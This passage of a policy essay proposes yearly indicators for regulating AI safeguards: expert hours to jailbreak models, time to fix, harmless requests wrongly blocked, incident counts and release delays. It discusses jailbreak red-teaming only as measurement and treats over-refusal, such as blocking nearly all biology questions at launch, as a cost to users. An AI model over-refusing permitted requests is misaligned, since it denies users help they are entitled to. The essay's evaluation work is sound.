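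Attackers also improve, so testers should attack last year's model again with this year's methods. Suppose that model took seven hours to break last year and takes two hours now. A new model that takes seven hours is then 3.5 times as hard to break as the old one, even though both took seven hours when first tested.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. This can show progress but not whether the new model is well protected. The gap between the best and worst developers' safeguards matters more to a regulator, since attackers can switch to the least protected model.

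Missing models can distort the figures too. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. If three models would take testers 2, 4 and 9 hours to break, the average is 5 hours. If testers never see the weakest one, the average rises to 6.5 hours and the industry appears safer than it is.

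### Fixes, blocked requests and incidents

The time from a report to a fix measures how quickly a developer responds when a safeguard fails. For the jailbreak behind the June order, 18 days passed between the order and Anthropic's announcement of a new classifier. The actual response time may be longer, because it should be counted from when the company first learned of the problem.

A quick fix may also be narrow. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before GPT-5.6's launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The statistics also leave out flaws that are never reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

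The easiest way to fix a jailbreak quickly is to block more of everything, so regulators also need to count blocked harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because, Anthropic explained, it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Release dates alone would not show this effect on users, who had requests blocked instead of waiting longer for the model.

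On OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1%. But the test counts only the model's own refusals and leaves out requests blocked by separate classifiers, so it doesn't measure how often users have harmless requests turned down overall.

Incident reports are the hardest numbers to interpret because they depend on how many incidents developers report as well as how many occur. Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents in one year and report 25% of them, then have 30 the next year and report 60%. Reports rise from 10 to 18 while incidents fall by a quarter. A new reporting channel can also increase reports without an increase in incidents. Anthropic announced a public programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks on 30 June, so more reports in July would be weak evidence that the model had become easier to break.

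Officials can estimate the unreported incidents by comparing two independent lists. If companies report 15 incidents, journalists and outside researchers find 12, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30

Companies reported 6 of the 12 incidents that outsiders found, so their 15 reports are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. That estimate is probably too low, because spectacular incidents seem more likely than others to appear on both lists.

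### Release delays and secret criteria

Outsiders can easily measure a release delay only when the company announces its plans, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Usually they don't know when a model was ready. Even if they did, they would not know why the company released it late. The company may have been waiting for a government review, more computing power or a better moment to compete with a rival.

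The unpublished federal testing framework makes this much worse in the United States. Axios reported that even after officials briefed companies on the framework in August, it was unclear how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn. If the average delay rises next year, outsiders will not be able to tell how much of it came from government testing, companies fixing faults, or ordinary lateness.

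### A yearly table

Governments could avoid many of these mistakes by publishing each indicator together with a number that helps explain it:

| Indicator | Figure to publish each year | Public data so far | Number to publish with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of safeguards | Median expert hours to find a universal jailbreak, by kind of misuse | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours for two models (biology, 2024–2025) | Hours for last year's model with this year's methods; models not submitted |
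| Time to fix | Median days from a report to a fix that passes a new test | 18 days from the June order to the announced fix | Share of fixes that testers get past within 90 days |
| Harmless requests blocked | Share of harmless requests blocked by the whole system | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 after August | Share of harmful test requests blocked |
| Incident reports | Number by severity | No public count in California | Share that outsiders found first |
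| Release delay | Median days from finished model to general release | About 13 days for GPT-5.6 | Days spent in government review |

The definitions need to stay the same from year to year. When officials have to change one, they should calculate the figure under both definitions for a year so that readers can connect the old series to the new one. They should also start collecting data before a rule takes effect. New York and Illinois have only a few weeks left to record how developers behave without their laws.

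### Whether governments should publish

The British government has already published some of this. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models since late 2023 but shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, it published its first public overview, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as an accessible summary meant to cut through hype. The overview leaves out the details of the most dangerous test tasks.

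There are serious reasons to be cautious about publishing detailed test results. An attacker could use a table of named models and hours to choose which model to try first. Developers who know exactly what a test measures may train for the test instead of improving their safeguards. Companies may also stop submitting models to a body that depends on voluntary access if the results embarrass them.

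Most of these objections apply to details rather than yearly totals. An attacker learns little from a median for the whole industry, especially if officials publish it after developers have fixed the flaws. Secrecy also carries a security risk, because a government that keeps the results to itself may go on using a rule that doesn't work.

If a government removes companies' names, researchers cannot compare covered with uncovered developers. It could instead replace each name with a code and state only whether the rule covers that company. With six developers, competitors would probably guess some of the names, so officials should wait until each model is out of use before releasing its individual result. They could publish the average for each group every year, which is enough for a difference-in-differences estimate, and give approved researchers the individual figures needed for a permutation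 test.
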